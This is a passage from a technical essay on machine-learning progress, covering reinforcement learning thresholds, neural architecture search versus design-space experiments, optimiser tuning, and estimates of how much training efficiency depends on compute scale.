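If one answer in 16 is right, it scores about 3.9 and the others about −0.26. Training makes the right answer more likely and the others slightly less likely. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, no answer is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from the question. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) notes that practitioners therefore routinely discard problems that a model always or never solves.

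The threshold is steep but not absolute. If a model solves a question 10% of the time, 81% of its groups contain a right answer. At 0.1% only 1.6% do, and at one in a million it takes about 60,000 groups on average to get a right answer. As in the first section, the expected number of attempts is $1/p$, but here each attempt is an answer to a question. DeepSeek started from a base model that solved 15.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition (AIME), and reinforcement learning raised this to 77.9%.

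In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested reinforcement learning below the threshold. They asked a model with 1.5 billion parameters to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to the end of one branch. With ten branches of length ten, the model never succeeded, and its success rate stayed at zero under all four training methods they tried, including ones designed to reward partial progress or encourage varied answers. All four methods worked with three branches of length three, where the model began with about 20% success.

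Mixing in easier problems with five branches of length five did help. The model learned these and then the hard ones, with no change to the training method. But the choice of easy problems mattered, because after practice on graphs with two branches, the model often explored only two branches of the hard ones.

Occasional success isn't always enough for training to find the correct reasoning. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses a simple case in which a wrong line of reasoning still reaches the right answer half the time. Training settles on the correct reasoning if the base model is good enough, but otherwise it can reinforce the wrong one.

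Compute matters here because larger models that train for longer tend to succeed more often from the start. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) ran reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models learned more from the same compute and the same number of problems, although the advantage began to level off above 32 billion. They found a smooth curve with no sudden jump. However, their problems had been filtered by difficulty, which probably removed many that would have given small models no signal.

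The threshold is clearer on long tasks. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) compares models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. When only success at the end earned a reward, the smallest model made little clear progress early on, while the largest learned quickly.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of the base model by training small models to play chess. The models first learned to predict human moves (pretraining), then practised on puzzles with known solutions (reinforcement learning). Models that were better at predicting human moves did better after reinforcement learning, and models that had seen more games also improved faster. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew.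 A billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed a similar pattern.

Chess also let Shen and colleagues measure the probability the model assigned to each move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% into the top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely. In the larger models, the chance of at least one success in 16 tries hardly improved. Much of the gain came from solving puzzles reliably that the models had previously solved only occasionally.

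Size alone doesn't decide which models are over the threshold. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) collects scores on the same AIME problems:

| Model | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 32 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning | 47.0 |
| DeepSeek, 32 billion | Imitating DeepSeek-R1's answers | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | Imitating DeepSeek-R1's answers | 55.5 |
| SimpleRL-Zero, 7 billion | Reinforcement learning | 36.7 |
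| Oat-Zero, 7 billion | Reinforcement learning | 43.3 |
| Xiaomi's MiMo, 7 billion | Reinforcement learning | 56.4 |

According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek concluded from the first two rows that small models do better by imitating a stronger one. The rows also show that a 32-billion-parameter model could reason much better than it did after reinforcement learning. As with the plain 56-layer network, good parameters existed, but training did not reach them. Within a few months, MiMo, a 7-billion-parameter model built on a different base model with the same general approach, beat DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model.

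Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) describes it as rather likely that reinforcement learning brings larger gains at larger scale, but reports no conclusive evidence. This is partly because reinforcement learning comes after several other stages of training, which also differ between models. There is much stronger evidence for a threshold in the starting success rate than for one in model size.

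### Using a trained model as a part

Reinforcement learning on reasoning also depends on a base model that has already been trained. In the chess experiment, a move consists of four tokens from a vocabulary of 81. A model with random parameters would produce a particular move about once in 43 million tries, and a particular pair of moves about once in two million billion. A language model has a far larger vocabulary and writes much longer answers, so with random parameters it would produce a particular answer even less often. Pretraining raises the success rate enough for reinforcement learning to work, so the pretrained model becomes a component of a design that nobody could train from scratch.

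AlphaZero is one exception. It learned to play board games by playing against itself, without any human examples. Two equally bad players still produce a winner fairly often, so it had useful feedback from the beginning, which a wrong answer to a mathematics problem doesn't provide.

Reuse also spreads improvements to other designs. He and colleagues built systems that find and label the objects in a picture, using a network that had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs. When they replaced an older classifier with a 101-layer residual one and changed nothing else, the score on a standard test rose from 21.2 to 27.2. (This doesn't show that such a system needs a pretrained part, only that a better part helps.)

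Suppose a base model takes 1,000 units of compute to train, and each design built on it takes one more unit to test. A group with 100 units can't train the base model, so it can't test any of these designs. If someone else publishes the base model, as DeepSeek did, the same group can test 100 of them.

### Innovations that do both

Many innovations make new designs possible and also make old ones easier to get right. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much less compute it took to match AlexNet, counting only the final training run. They noted as a limitation that some improvements also widen the range of settings under which models train stably and reach good results, which saves failed attempts that their figures leave out.

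Batch normalisation, a common form of the normalisation described earlier, is an example. Hernandez and Brown tried a few times to train an efficient image classifier called ShuffleNet without it, and the network never learned. They suspect that careful initialisation would have fixed this. For another network, batch normalisation cut the compute needed to reach a given accuracy by a factor of 14.

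Under the first section's convention, an innovation like this can count as added reach for one group and as saved attempts for another. Suppose one setting in 2,000 works for some architecture, and a new form of normalisation raises this to one in 20. A group that can run 100 attempts had a 5% chance of success before and now has a 99% chance, so the architecture is now within its reach. A group that can run 10,000 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded anyway, but now needs about 20 attempts instead of 2,000.

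The same innovation can also have different effects on different targets:

| Innovation | Brought within reach | Saved on existing designs |
|---|---|---|
| Residual connections | Accurate networks of 50 layers or more | An 18-layer network learned faster, with the same final accuracy |
| FlashAttention | Better-than-chance results on Path-X | GPT-2 trained 1.7 times faster at the same text length |
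| GPUs | Large networks for groups without thousands of CPU cores | Each attempt took less time |

Hernandez and Brown's other caveat is about new capabilities. Their record begins with AlexNet, so it leaves out the progress that made AlexNet possible. A breakthrough may take the resources needed for a new capability from "totally infeasible" to "merely high", in the words of OpenAI's summary of the work. Nobody runs the infeasible version, so the reduction never appears in the data. They argue that new capabilities are probably a larger part of progress than the efficiency gains they could measure, and they support this with thought experiments. In one, they guess that scaling up an early game-playing system to match AlphaGo at Go could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute. The argument is plausible, but it gives no reliable estimate of what share of progress comes from new capabilities.

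A group's compute budget can also be used to classify these cases. Suppose a capability used to need 10,000 units of compute, a group has 100, and a breakthrough cuts the requirement to 50, a 200-fold reduction. The first factor of 100 brings the requirement down to the group's budget, so it counts as added reach. The remaining factor of two is a saving. If a later improvement cuts the requirement from 50 to 5, that whole reduction is a saving.

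Compute budgets also grow. If this group's compute rises fourfold a year, it would have reached the original 10,000 units in a little over three years without the breakthrough, which only made the design reachable sooner. Residual connections seem to have done more than save time, since deeper networks without them stayed worse than shallower ones even with three times the training.

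## In controlled comparisons, does the search or the design space matter more?

Better search methods and new kinds of design usually arrive together, so the history of machine learning doesn't show how much each contributed. Researchers can separate them in experiments by fixing the set of possible designs and changing how they search it, or by fixing the search method and changing the set. The results depend mostly on how common good designs are. Clever search adds a lot over random choice when good designs are rare, but little when people have already built a space full of them.

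### How a program searches for an architecture

Neural architecture search, in which a program looks for a good architecture, suits both kinds of experiment because researchers have to write both the search method and the set of designs in code. *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divides neural architecture search into three parts. The search space is the set of architectures the program may choose from, the search strategy determines which of them to try, and the performance estimation strategy estimates how good each one is.

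A search space is only the part of a group's design space that somebody has written down for the program. Removing bad designs can therefore improve a search space, even though this doesn't let people build anything new.

Most programs design a small block, called a cell, and stack copies of it into a full network. In a standard search space for language models, the cell has eight nodes. Each node takes its input from one earlier node or from the cell's own input, and applies one of four simple functions. The first node has one possible input, the second has two, and so on, so there are $8! \times 4^8$, or about 2.6 billion, possible cells.

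The earliest searches took thousands of GPU-days because they trained each candidate from scratch. Weight sharing reduced this to about one GPU-day. It trains a single large network that contains every candidate, then scores a candidate by switching off the rest of the network.

The ENAS paper, *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018), introduced this method. In ENAS, a second network, the controller, proposes candidates and learns from their scores. To check that the controller mattered, the paper compared the controller's choices with one random design from each of two search spaces. On the CIFAR-10 images, the controller's designs had error rates of 4.23% and 3.54%, compared with 5.86% and 6.77% for the random designs. The paper concluded that training the controller was crucial. But one random design per space is a very small sample, and other researchers soon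 repeated the comparison with more.

### Same space, different search

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) compared random search with DARTS, a leading method that starts with a blend of all the operations and gradually learns which to keep. Both methods had about the same computing time and used the same search spaces, one for CIFAR-10 and one for the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text. The score for text is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

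| Search method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| Random, as earlier researchers ran it (8 and 24 designs) | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random with early stopping (over 300 and over 700 designs) | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| ENAS | 58.6 | 2.91% (best result) |
| DARTS, rerun | 55.9 | 2.78% |

Much of DARTS's apparent advantage came from comparing it with too few random designs. The remaining differences are about as large as the variation between runs. When Li and Talwalkar repeated random search with weight sharing on the Penn Treebank, they got a perplexity of 56.5 instead of 55.5. They also checked 12 architecture search papers from leading conferences, and none provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

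*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) distinguishes random search, which tests many designs and keeps the best, from random sampling, which draws a single design and keeps it. Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating The Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, used random sampling as their baseline, so a search method that worked at all should have beaten it easily. They ran each method ten times. On the Penn Treebank, random designs had an average perplexity of 60.1, compared with 59.9 for ENAS, 60.6 for DARTS and 62.0 for NAO, which learns to predict how good a design will be. On CIFAR-10, random designs averaged 96.5% accuracy, and all four search methods tested there differed from that by less than half a percentage point.

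The explanation could be that nearly all the designs were equally good, or that the searches missed better ones. To find out which, Yu and colleagues used NASBench-101, a table of 423,624 image architectures that other researchers had already trained and measured. The best design in the table has an accuracy of 95.1%. ENAS, DARTS and NAO had ten runs each, and the best design each method found had an accuracy between 92.5% and 93.3%, so the searches had missed better designs.

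Weight sharing was largely responsible for the poor results. The ranking of designs by shared weights had a correlation of only 0.195 with their true ranking (on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). At that correlation, ranking by shared weights picks the better of two designs about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. When Yu and colleagues let ENAS and NAO learn from the true accuracies instead, the accuracy of the best designs rose to about 94%, and NAO's best design ranked 3,543rd in the table.

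The best of ten NAO runs now had an estimated 92% chance of beating the best of ten random designs. This overstates the search's advantage, because the comparison doesn't count all the designs whose accuracies NAO looked up along the way. A random search that looked up about 120 designs would, on average, also find one ranked about 3,500th. But in *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), even a random search of 2,000 designs from the same table fell about half a percentage point short of the best possible choice.

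*A Study of the Learning Progress in Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (Singh, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the ENAS controller learned anything useful. It compared the architecture that scored best after the controller's first round of training with the one that scored best at the end, training both from scratch. In six of nine runs on CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100, the two differed by less than 0.7 percentage points. In one run the later architecture was 1.3 points worse, and in two it was almost 3 points better.

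Singh and colleagues describe the learning curves as completely flat, which is a fair summary of most runs. In the two exceptions, the early design was unusually bad, with an accuracy of about 77% where others reached about 80%. The search may have improved on an unlucky start, but a second random draw would probably have done the same.

### When good designs are rare

These studies used small datasets and search spaces that experts had filled with good parts, and later work narrowed the conclusion. Yu, Ranftl and Salzmann (2021), in *An Analysis of Super-Net Heuristics in Weight-Sharing NAS*, found that weight sharing works much better when researchers train the shared network properly. Even then, simple random search did about as well as the complex methods, so the improvement came from evaluating designs better rather than from choosing them by a better rule.

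Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, found a clear advantage for search on a harder task. They looked for networks that could classify ImageNet photographs within a fixed number of milliseconds, and repeated the experiment in three search spaces of increasing size. The table gives the accuracy of the networks in each:

| Search space | Number of designs | One random design | Best of 20 random | Best of 250 random | Their search |
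|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | about $10^{21}$ | 74.1% | 75.4% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| With layer widths left open | about $10^{28}$ | 72.1% | 74.4% | 74.8% | 76.4% |
| With newer components as well | about $10^{43}$ | 71.7% | 74.1% | 74.9% | 76.6% |

One run of the search takes about as much compute as training 15 to 30 random designs, so the fairest comparison is with the best of 20 random designs. The advantage of search over random choice grew from 0.9 points in the smallest space to 2.5 in the largest. A larger space made random designs worse and choosing designs well more valuable, as the models of search predict.

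The same table compares larger design spaces with the standard one, in which experts had fixed the width of each layer using results from an earlier search that took more computation. When the widths were left open, a random design was two points less accurate, while the search's result was almost unchanged. The search had replaced the manual choice of widths but hadn't found a better network. Adding newer components raised accuracy slightly and cut the time per image from 84 milliseconds to about 58.

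However, previously published networks already had accuracies of 76.2%, 76.2% and 76.5% in the three spaces. The search matched or beat them by at most 0.2 points.

*AutoML-Zero* shows how many attempts a search needs when it builds programs from only 65 basic mathematical operations, without ready-made parts designed by experts. For linear regression, one of the easier tasks, one program in ten million was acceptable. On some other simple tasks, good programs were as rare as one in a trillion. A single processor core testing 10,000 programs a second would need about three years to find one that rare by random search.

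On linear regression, evolutionary search was five times as efficient as random search. On tasks with curved relationships, random search found nothing, while evolution discovered small neural networks and a way to train them. Evolution can do this because it improves partly working programs, whereas random search has to get the whole program right at once.

This took 10,000 processes in the main experiments, and a typical run lasted five days. At the stated speeds, that is enough to try roughly ten trillion programs. The best one distinguished between pairs of CIFAR-10 categories with 84.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a small hand-designed neural network tuned with the same total compute. The program used known techniques, such as averaging a network's parameters over the course of training.

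Good designs are much more common in most search spaces. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of 1,000 papers, recommends random search as a baseline because it often does surprisingly well, though not in some large spaces. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), random and evolutionary search explored the same space, and each did better on three of the six tasks.

### Same search, different space

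The opposite experiment uses random sampling throughout and changes the search space. Radosavovic, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition*, argue that researchers should compare the whole distribution of results in each space and not just the best model from each. If $n$ random designs have errors $e_1, \dots, e_n$, then

$$F(e) = \frac{\text{number of designs with error below } e}{n}$$

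$F(e)$ is the hit rate for a target error of $e$, so plotting it shows the hit rate for every possible target.

The method can expose misleading comparisons. Radosavovic and colleagues compared two spaces of image networks that differed only in the ranges of values they allowed. One seemed clearly better, mostly because it contained more large networks, and most of the difference disappeared when they compared networks with the same number of parameters or operations. They also found significant differences between the spaces used in well-known architecture searches, and suspect that these differences explain some of the progress that researchers had credited to better search methods.

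A year later, Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020) used the same tool to improve a design space, in *Designing Network Design Spaces*. They started with networks made of four stages, each with four settings: the number of blocks, their width, and the bottleneck ratio and group width, which control the structure inside each block. They trained 500 random networks briefly, looked for patterns in the good ones, turned a pattern into a rule, and sampled again from the designs that fit it.

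| Rule added | Free settings | Designs left | Effect on the distribution of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ | |
| Same bottleneck ratio in every stage | 13 | $6.8 \times 10^{16}$ | Almost none |
| Same group width in every stage | 10 | $3.2 \times 10^{14}$ | Almost none |
| Width never falls from one stage to the next | 10 | $1.3 \times 10^{13}$ | Much better |
| Number of blocks never falls | 10 | $5.5 \times 10^{11}$ | Better |
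| Widths roughly follow a straight line | 6 | $3.0 \times 10^{8}$ | Better on average, with the best designs still included |

The final space, called RegNet, has about six billion times fewer designs than the original, and about 32 random draws are likely to include a good one. A smaller space can therefore be better, but the share of good designs in it matters much more than its size. The first two rules kept only about one design in 5,600, yet they hardly changed the chance of drawing a good one because they removed good and bad designs in equal proportion.

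Narrowing the design space took little compute. A hundred of the brief training runs used about as much as one full run of ResNet-50, a standard residual network, so each sample of 500 used about as much as five full runs. The rules also worked for larger networks, longer training, five-stage networks and other kinds of block.

In the first section's terms, RegNet mainly reduces the number of attempts needed, although it is sometimes used as an example of why the search space matters more than the search. Every RegNet design was already in the original space, and the researchers could have built it before they knew the rules. Knowing the rules made each attempt more likely to produce a good design.

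Adding a component is different, and results from the same paper make it possible to compare the two effects. ResNeXt is a residual network that splits part of each block's calculation into separate groups. RegNetX uses the same parts as ResNeXt but arranges them by the new rules. RegNetY adds "squeeze-and-excitation", a small extra step that lets the network strengthen or weaken whole sets of features. All of these networks went through the same kind of training, and the table gives their ImageNet error rates:

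| Operations per image | ResNet | ResNeXt (adds groups) | RegNetX (better arrangement) | RegNetY (adds squeeze-and-excitation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4 billion | 23.2% | 21.9% | 21.4% | 20.6% |
| About 8 billion | 21.4% | 20.7% | 20.7% | 20.1% |

At the smaller size, the two added components lowered the error by 2.1 percentage points and the better arrangement lowered it by 0.5. At the larger size, the components lowered it by 1.3 points and the arrangement made no difference. Adding components therefore helped more than rearranging existing ones. But experts had already spent years arranging ResNeXt by hand, which left less room for improvement. The comparison also leaves out the attempts it took to invent the two components.

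### The best of many attempts

For methods that people design by hand, researchers usually report the best result they found. Extra attempts raise the expected best result even if they don't involve any better designs. If the scores of a method's possible settings are spread evenly between 70 and 80, the best of $n$ random attempts averages

$$70 + 10 \times \frac{n}{n+1}$$

One attempt averages 75, the best of four averages 78, and the best of nine averages 79. A team that tries nine settings of its new method and one of the old method will therefore report an improvement of 4 points on average, even if the two methods are equally good.

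In a 2019 study, Radosavovic and colleagues repeatedly drew one group of 100 networks and another of 1,000 from the same space of residual networks. The best network in the larger group beat the best in the smaller group in 90% of trials, close to the 91% expected from the larger group having 1,000 of the 1,100 networks.

*Show Your Work* (2019) proposes reporting the expected best score for every computing budget instead of a single best score. Readers could then see whether one method beats another after the same number of attempts. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) identifies and corrects a flaw in the earlier paper's formula for estimating these expected scores from recorded results. The formula treats each attempt as a draw from the recorded scores in which the same score can come up more than once. With recorded scores of 70, 75 and 80, it estimates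 the best of three attempts at 78.3, although the best of those three scores is 80.

### Old designs with equal tuning

When researchers tune old and new methods equally, much of the apparent progress can disappear. Around 2018, large studies of language models found that the LSTM, then about 20 years old, could beat newer architectures if researchers explored its settings thoroughly. Li and Talwalkar's results include a similar case, in which automatic tuning improved an LSTM's perplexity on the Penn Treebank from 57.3 to 56.3, about as good as the best of over 300 random new cells. Another LSTM reached 54.4, better than every cell the search programs had found, with a change to the output layer, which is outside the cell they were searching.

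LSTMs didn't stay competitive. The earlier studies used small models and compared LSTMs with the rivals of the time. Gundlach and colleagues found that modern Transformers are far more compute-efficient than LSTMs. Tuning designs equally can show that a supposed improvement isn't real, but it doesn't show that an old design will stay competitive with later ones or at larger scales.

Training recipes can hide differences between architectures too. EfficientNet-B5, an image network designed partly by automated search, has a published ImageNet error of 16.7%. When Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues trained the same network with their shorter and simpler recipe, its error was 21.5%. A RegNetY that does slightly less computation had an error of 20.1% with that recipe. Comparing the published 16.7% with RegNetY's 20.1% would make EfficientNet-B5 look like the better architecture, but its advantage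 came from the training.

More recent evidence concerns optimisers, the rules that turn the training signal into changes to a model's parameters. AdamW is the standard optimiser for language models, and many papers report replacements that train 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimiser by changing one setting at a time, keeping the best value, and repeating the process until nothing improved. This would have taken too much compute for the largest models, so they extrapolated the best settings from smaller ones.

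The usual AdamW baseline was badly tuned. Many of the papers had copied its settings from GPT-3, and changing only the learning rate made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of the claimed improvements. Giving every optimiser the same settings isn't a fair test either. Lion, for example, works best with a weight decay (a setting that shrinks the parameters a little at each step) of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1.

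With careful tuning, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones treat a layer's parameters as a table instead of adjusting each number separately. They were about 1.3 times as fast on models of up to 520 million parameters, so the new idea did help. At 1.2 billion parameters, the largest size tested, they were only about 1.1 times as fast. These figures are based on how much text a model needs to reach a given loss. Each training step can take up to 10% longer with the new optimisers, which could cancel nearly all of the saving at the largest size.

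Even careful comparisons can disagree. In a study by Semenov and colleagues, also from 2025, two improved versions of AdamW beat Muon, one of the best new optimisers in Wen's tests. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to batch size. Semenov's most carefully tuned experiments used at most 100,000 tokens per training step, while Wen's used at least 400,000, and small batches favour methods that average out noise. So which optimiser is best depends on the hardware and the rest of the training recipe.

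The open contest AlgoPerf is designed to make such comparisons fair. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) explains that progress on training methods had stalled because researchers had no convincing way to compare them. The contest measures how long each method takes to reach a set result on several tasks, using identical hardware. For every setting, entrants must supply a default value or state exactly which values the tuning may try, so users don't have to choose any themselves.

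*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) reports that the two winning entries trained models 28% and 8% faster than their respective baselines. Five entries were each the best on at least one of the eight main tasks. New training methods therefore save time under equal conditions, but less than individual optimiser papers had claimed.

### What the spaces already contained

Nearly all these experiments used search spaces built from parts that already worked. RegNet began with residual blocks, and the three spaces that Bender and colleagues searched all contained strong published networks. The experiments therefore measure how much search adds after somebody has made the parts trainable.

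Suppose researchers had run the same comparison in 2014, before residual connections. Every search method would have learned to avoid networks of 50 layers or more, because these trained badly. The methods might well have finished close together, and the researchers might have concluded that there was little left to gain, even though adding residual connections to the design space would have improved results by making deep networks easier to train.

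Comparing a design space that includes a new component with one that doesn't can measure how much the component helps once it exists, but not how many attempts people needed to invent it or how likely they were to succeed. *AutoML-Zero* comes closest to testing invention because its programs start out empty. But its designers still chose the operations and the form of the programs, and no amount of searching would have found convolution (the basic operation of most image networks) or batch normalisation, because the space can't express either.

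## How much of the gain in training efficiency depends on scale?

Most of the measured gain in the efficiency of training language models probably comes from two changes whose benefit grows with compute. The main evidence is a long extrapolation from very small models, and it leaves out improvements in data. If the extrapolation is right, researchers with small budgets have gained much less from better methods than the usual figures suggest.

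### The two best-known estimates

For image recognition, Hernandez and Brown measured the compute that later networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy of 79.1% on the ImageNet test that allows five guesses. They trained these networks from public code and multiplied the compute per image by the number of images per pass and the number of passes needed. Between 2012 and 2019 the compute required fell 44-fold, halving every 16 months. The best network in 2019 needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as much compute per pass.

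Small choices affect this figure. AlexNet was within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also tried a harder target, the accuracy of a 50-layer residual network, and found that the compute required to reach it halved every 17 months. The pace was almost the same for both targets, so the gain showed no sign of depending on scale in that range.

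For language models, the standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to about 230 published language models from 2012 to 2023. They began with a scaling law in which loss depends on the number of parameters and the amount of training data, then assumed that both became more effective each year. The part of the loss due to limited data $D$ in year $Y$ is

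$$\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\, e^{-b(Y - Y_0)}$$

where $\beta$ measures how much more data helps, $b$ measures how much a year of progress helps, and $B$ and $Y_0$ are constants. Data efficiency then grows at a rate of $b/\beta$ a year. The same calculation gives a rate for parameters, and the two rates add up to the growth in compute efficiency.

By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain, though later work often quotes that figure for 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation, and their data contain no direct comparison showing even a 10,000-fold gain. Versions of their model in which progress made the scaling curve steeper fitted almost as well, so the data couldn't clearly distinguish methods that improved every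 year from a few methods that worked better at larger scale.

### Why the language estimate may be too high

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that companies don't choose their datasets at random. A company with unusually good methods may need less data to beat its rivals. If so, extra data will seem to help less in published results than it really does, and the estimate of $\beta$ will be too low. Since the rate of progress is $b/\beta$, the estimate of progress will be too high.

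The estimate of $\beta$ from the 2024 model was about 0.04, while experiments that kept the method fixed gave about 0.37. Whitfill therefore suggests, as a first pass, that the estimated rate of progress is about nine times too high. Because growth compounds, the difference becomes much larger over several years. If $b$ is 0.04, for example, data efficiency grows 2.7-fold a year with $\beta = 0.04$, or about 8,000-fold in nine years. With $\beta = 0.37$, it grows 11% a year, or less than threefold in nine years.

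If the companies with the most data also have the best methods, the usual approach instead underestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year could look like 16.5% or 93%, depending on how companies chose their data. The two values of $\beta$ may also differ for other reasons, such as the size of the models in each study.

Applying the ninefold correction to the whole estimate would reduce 22,000 to about three. That is probably too low, since controlled experiments find a larger gain even in tiny models. In a 2026 newsletter post for Epoch AI, Ho called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" but still thought the compute requirement falls several-fold each year.

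### Taking a Transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues avoided the selection problem by training the models themselves. They started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative version, and measured how much more compute the changed model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising the input of each block instead of the output | 1.87 |
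| AdamW instead of SGD, a simpler optimiser | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the function inside each layer | 1.17 |
| A different learning-rate schedule | less than 1.05 |

Multiplying the individual gains, including the gain from replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer, gives a predicted total of 21.7x. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern Transformer directly with the LSTM, they measured a gain of only 7.9x. For four changes made since the first Transformers, the predicted gain is 3.55x and the measured gain was 1.33x.

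The parts of a modern model may work best together, in which case a single old part would reduce efficiency more there than it did in an old model. Suppose replacing either of two modern parts with its older version doubles the compute required, but replacing both still only doubles it. Multiplying the separate results would give a combined gain of four times, when the true gain is two times. Combining the improvements reported in separate papers can overstate progress for the same reason.

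Gundlach and colleagues then included rough estimates from other studies for changes they hadn't tested: factors of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This brought the total gain to a factor of 76 for very small models, but 22,000 is still about 290 times larger.

### A gain that grows with compute

The missing factor could come from methods that help more at larger scale. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters on web text, and tuned the learning rate for each architecture. They subtracted a floor of 1.9, their estimate of the lowest possible loss, and fitted a curve to the rest:

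$$L_{\text{LSTM}} - 1.9 = 39.7\, C^{-0.067} \qquad\quad L_{\text{Transformer}} - 1.9 = 86.2\, C^{-0.093}$$

Tenfold more compute cuts the remaining loss by 14% for the LSTM and 19% for the Transformer. Setting the two losses equal shows how much compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer trained with compute $C$:

$$C_{\text{LSTM}} \propto C^{\,0.093/0.067} \approx C^{1.39}$$

The gain is $C_{\text{LSTM}}/C$, where $C$ is the compute used by the new method, the Transformer. (In the first section, the $C$ in $f(C)$ is the old method's compute.) The gain therefore grows roughly as $C^{0.39}$, or 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. This is why the Transformer's advantage in the first section was larger at the stricter loss threshold.

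The newer components had no such effect. A Transformer with the older parts had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093. Changing the optimiser also made little difference to the exponent.

A method that never changes can look as if it is steadily improving. Suppose a new method appears in 2017, and its advantage over the old one doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If companies use ten times more compute every two years and change nothing else, the advantage doubles every two years.

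| Year | Compute used | Compute the old method would need | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2019 | 10 | 200 | 20 |
| 2021 | 100 | 4,000 | 40 |
| 2023 | 1,000 | 80,000 | 80 |

Efficiency relative to the old method seems to double every two years, even though nobody has discovered anything new since 2017. A group that still has one unit of compute in 2023 gets the same tenfold gain it got at the start. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of Transformers with one fixed design gains about 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, because notable models use about 4.1 times more compute each year.

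They extended their curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of total gain (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are logarithmic because gains multiply. If a tenfold gain and a hundredfold gain combine into a thousandfold one, the first accounts for a third and the second for two thirds. The two scale-dependent changes together account for 88%. The total gain is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. At $10^{16}$ FLOP the gain could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

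### The Kaplan error

The second scale-dependent change corrected a mistake about how to divide compute between model size and training data. With a fixed amount of compute, researchers can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated the best balance from experiments and recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in about equal proportion, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla.

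If compute rises 100-fold, Kaplan's rule calls for a model 29 times larger, trained on only 3.5 times as much text. Under the Chinchilla rule, model size and text both grow about tenfold.

Later studies traced the error to small experiments. Kaplan's group had not counted the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of a small model. They had also used the same length of warm-up at the start of training for every model size.

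Assuming that the Chinchilla scaling law is correct, Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how much compute Kaplan's rule wastes. It gives these values:

| Compute used (FLOP) | Multiple of the compute the Chinchilla rule needs |
|---|---|
| $10^{18}$ | 1.1 |
| $10^{19}$ | 1.0 |
| $10^{20}$ | 1.2 |
| $10^{21}$ | 1.8 |
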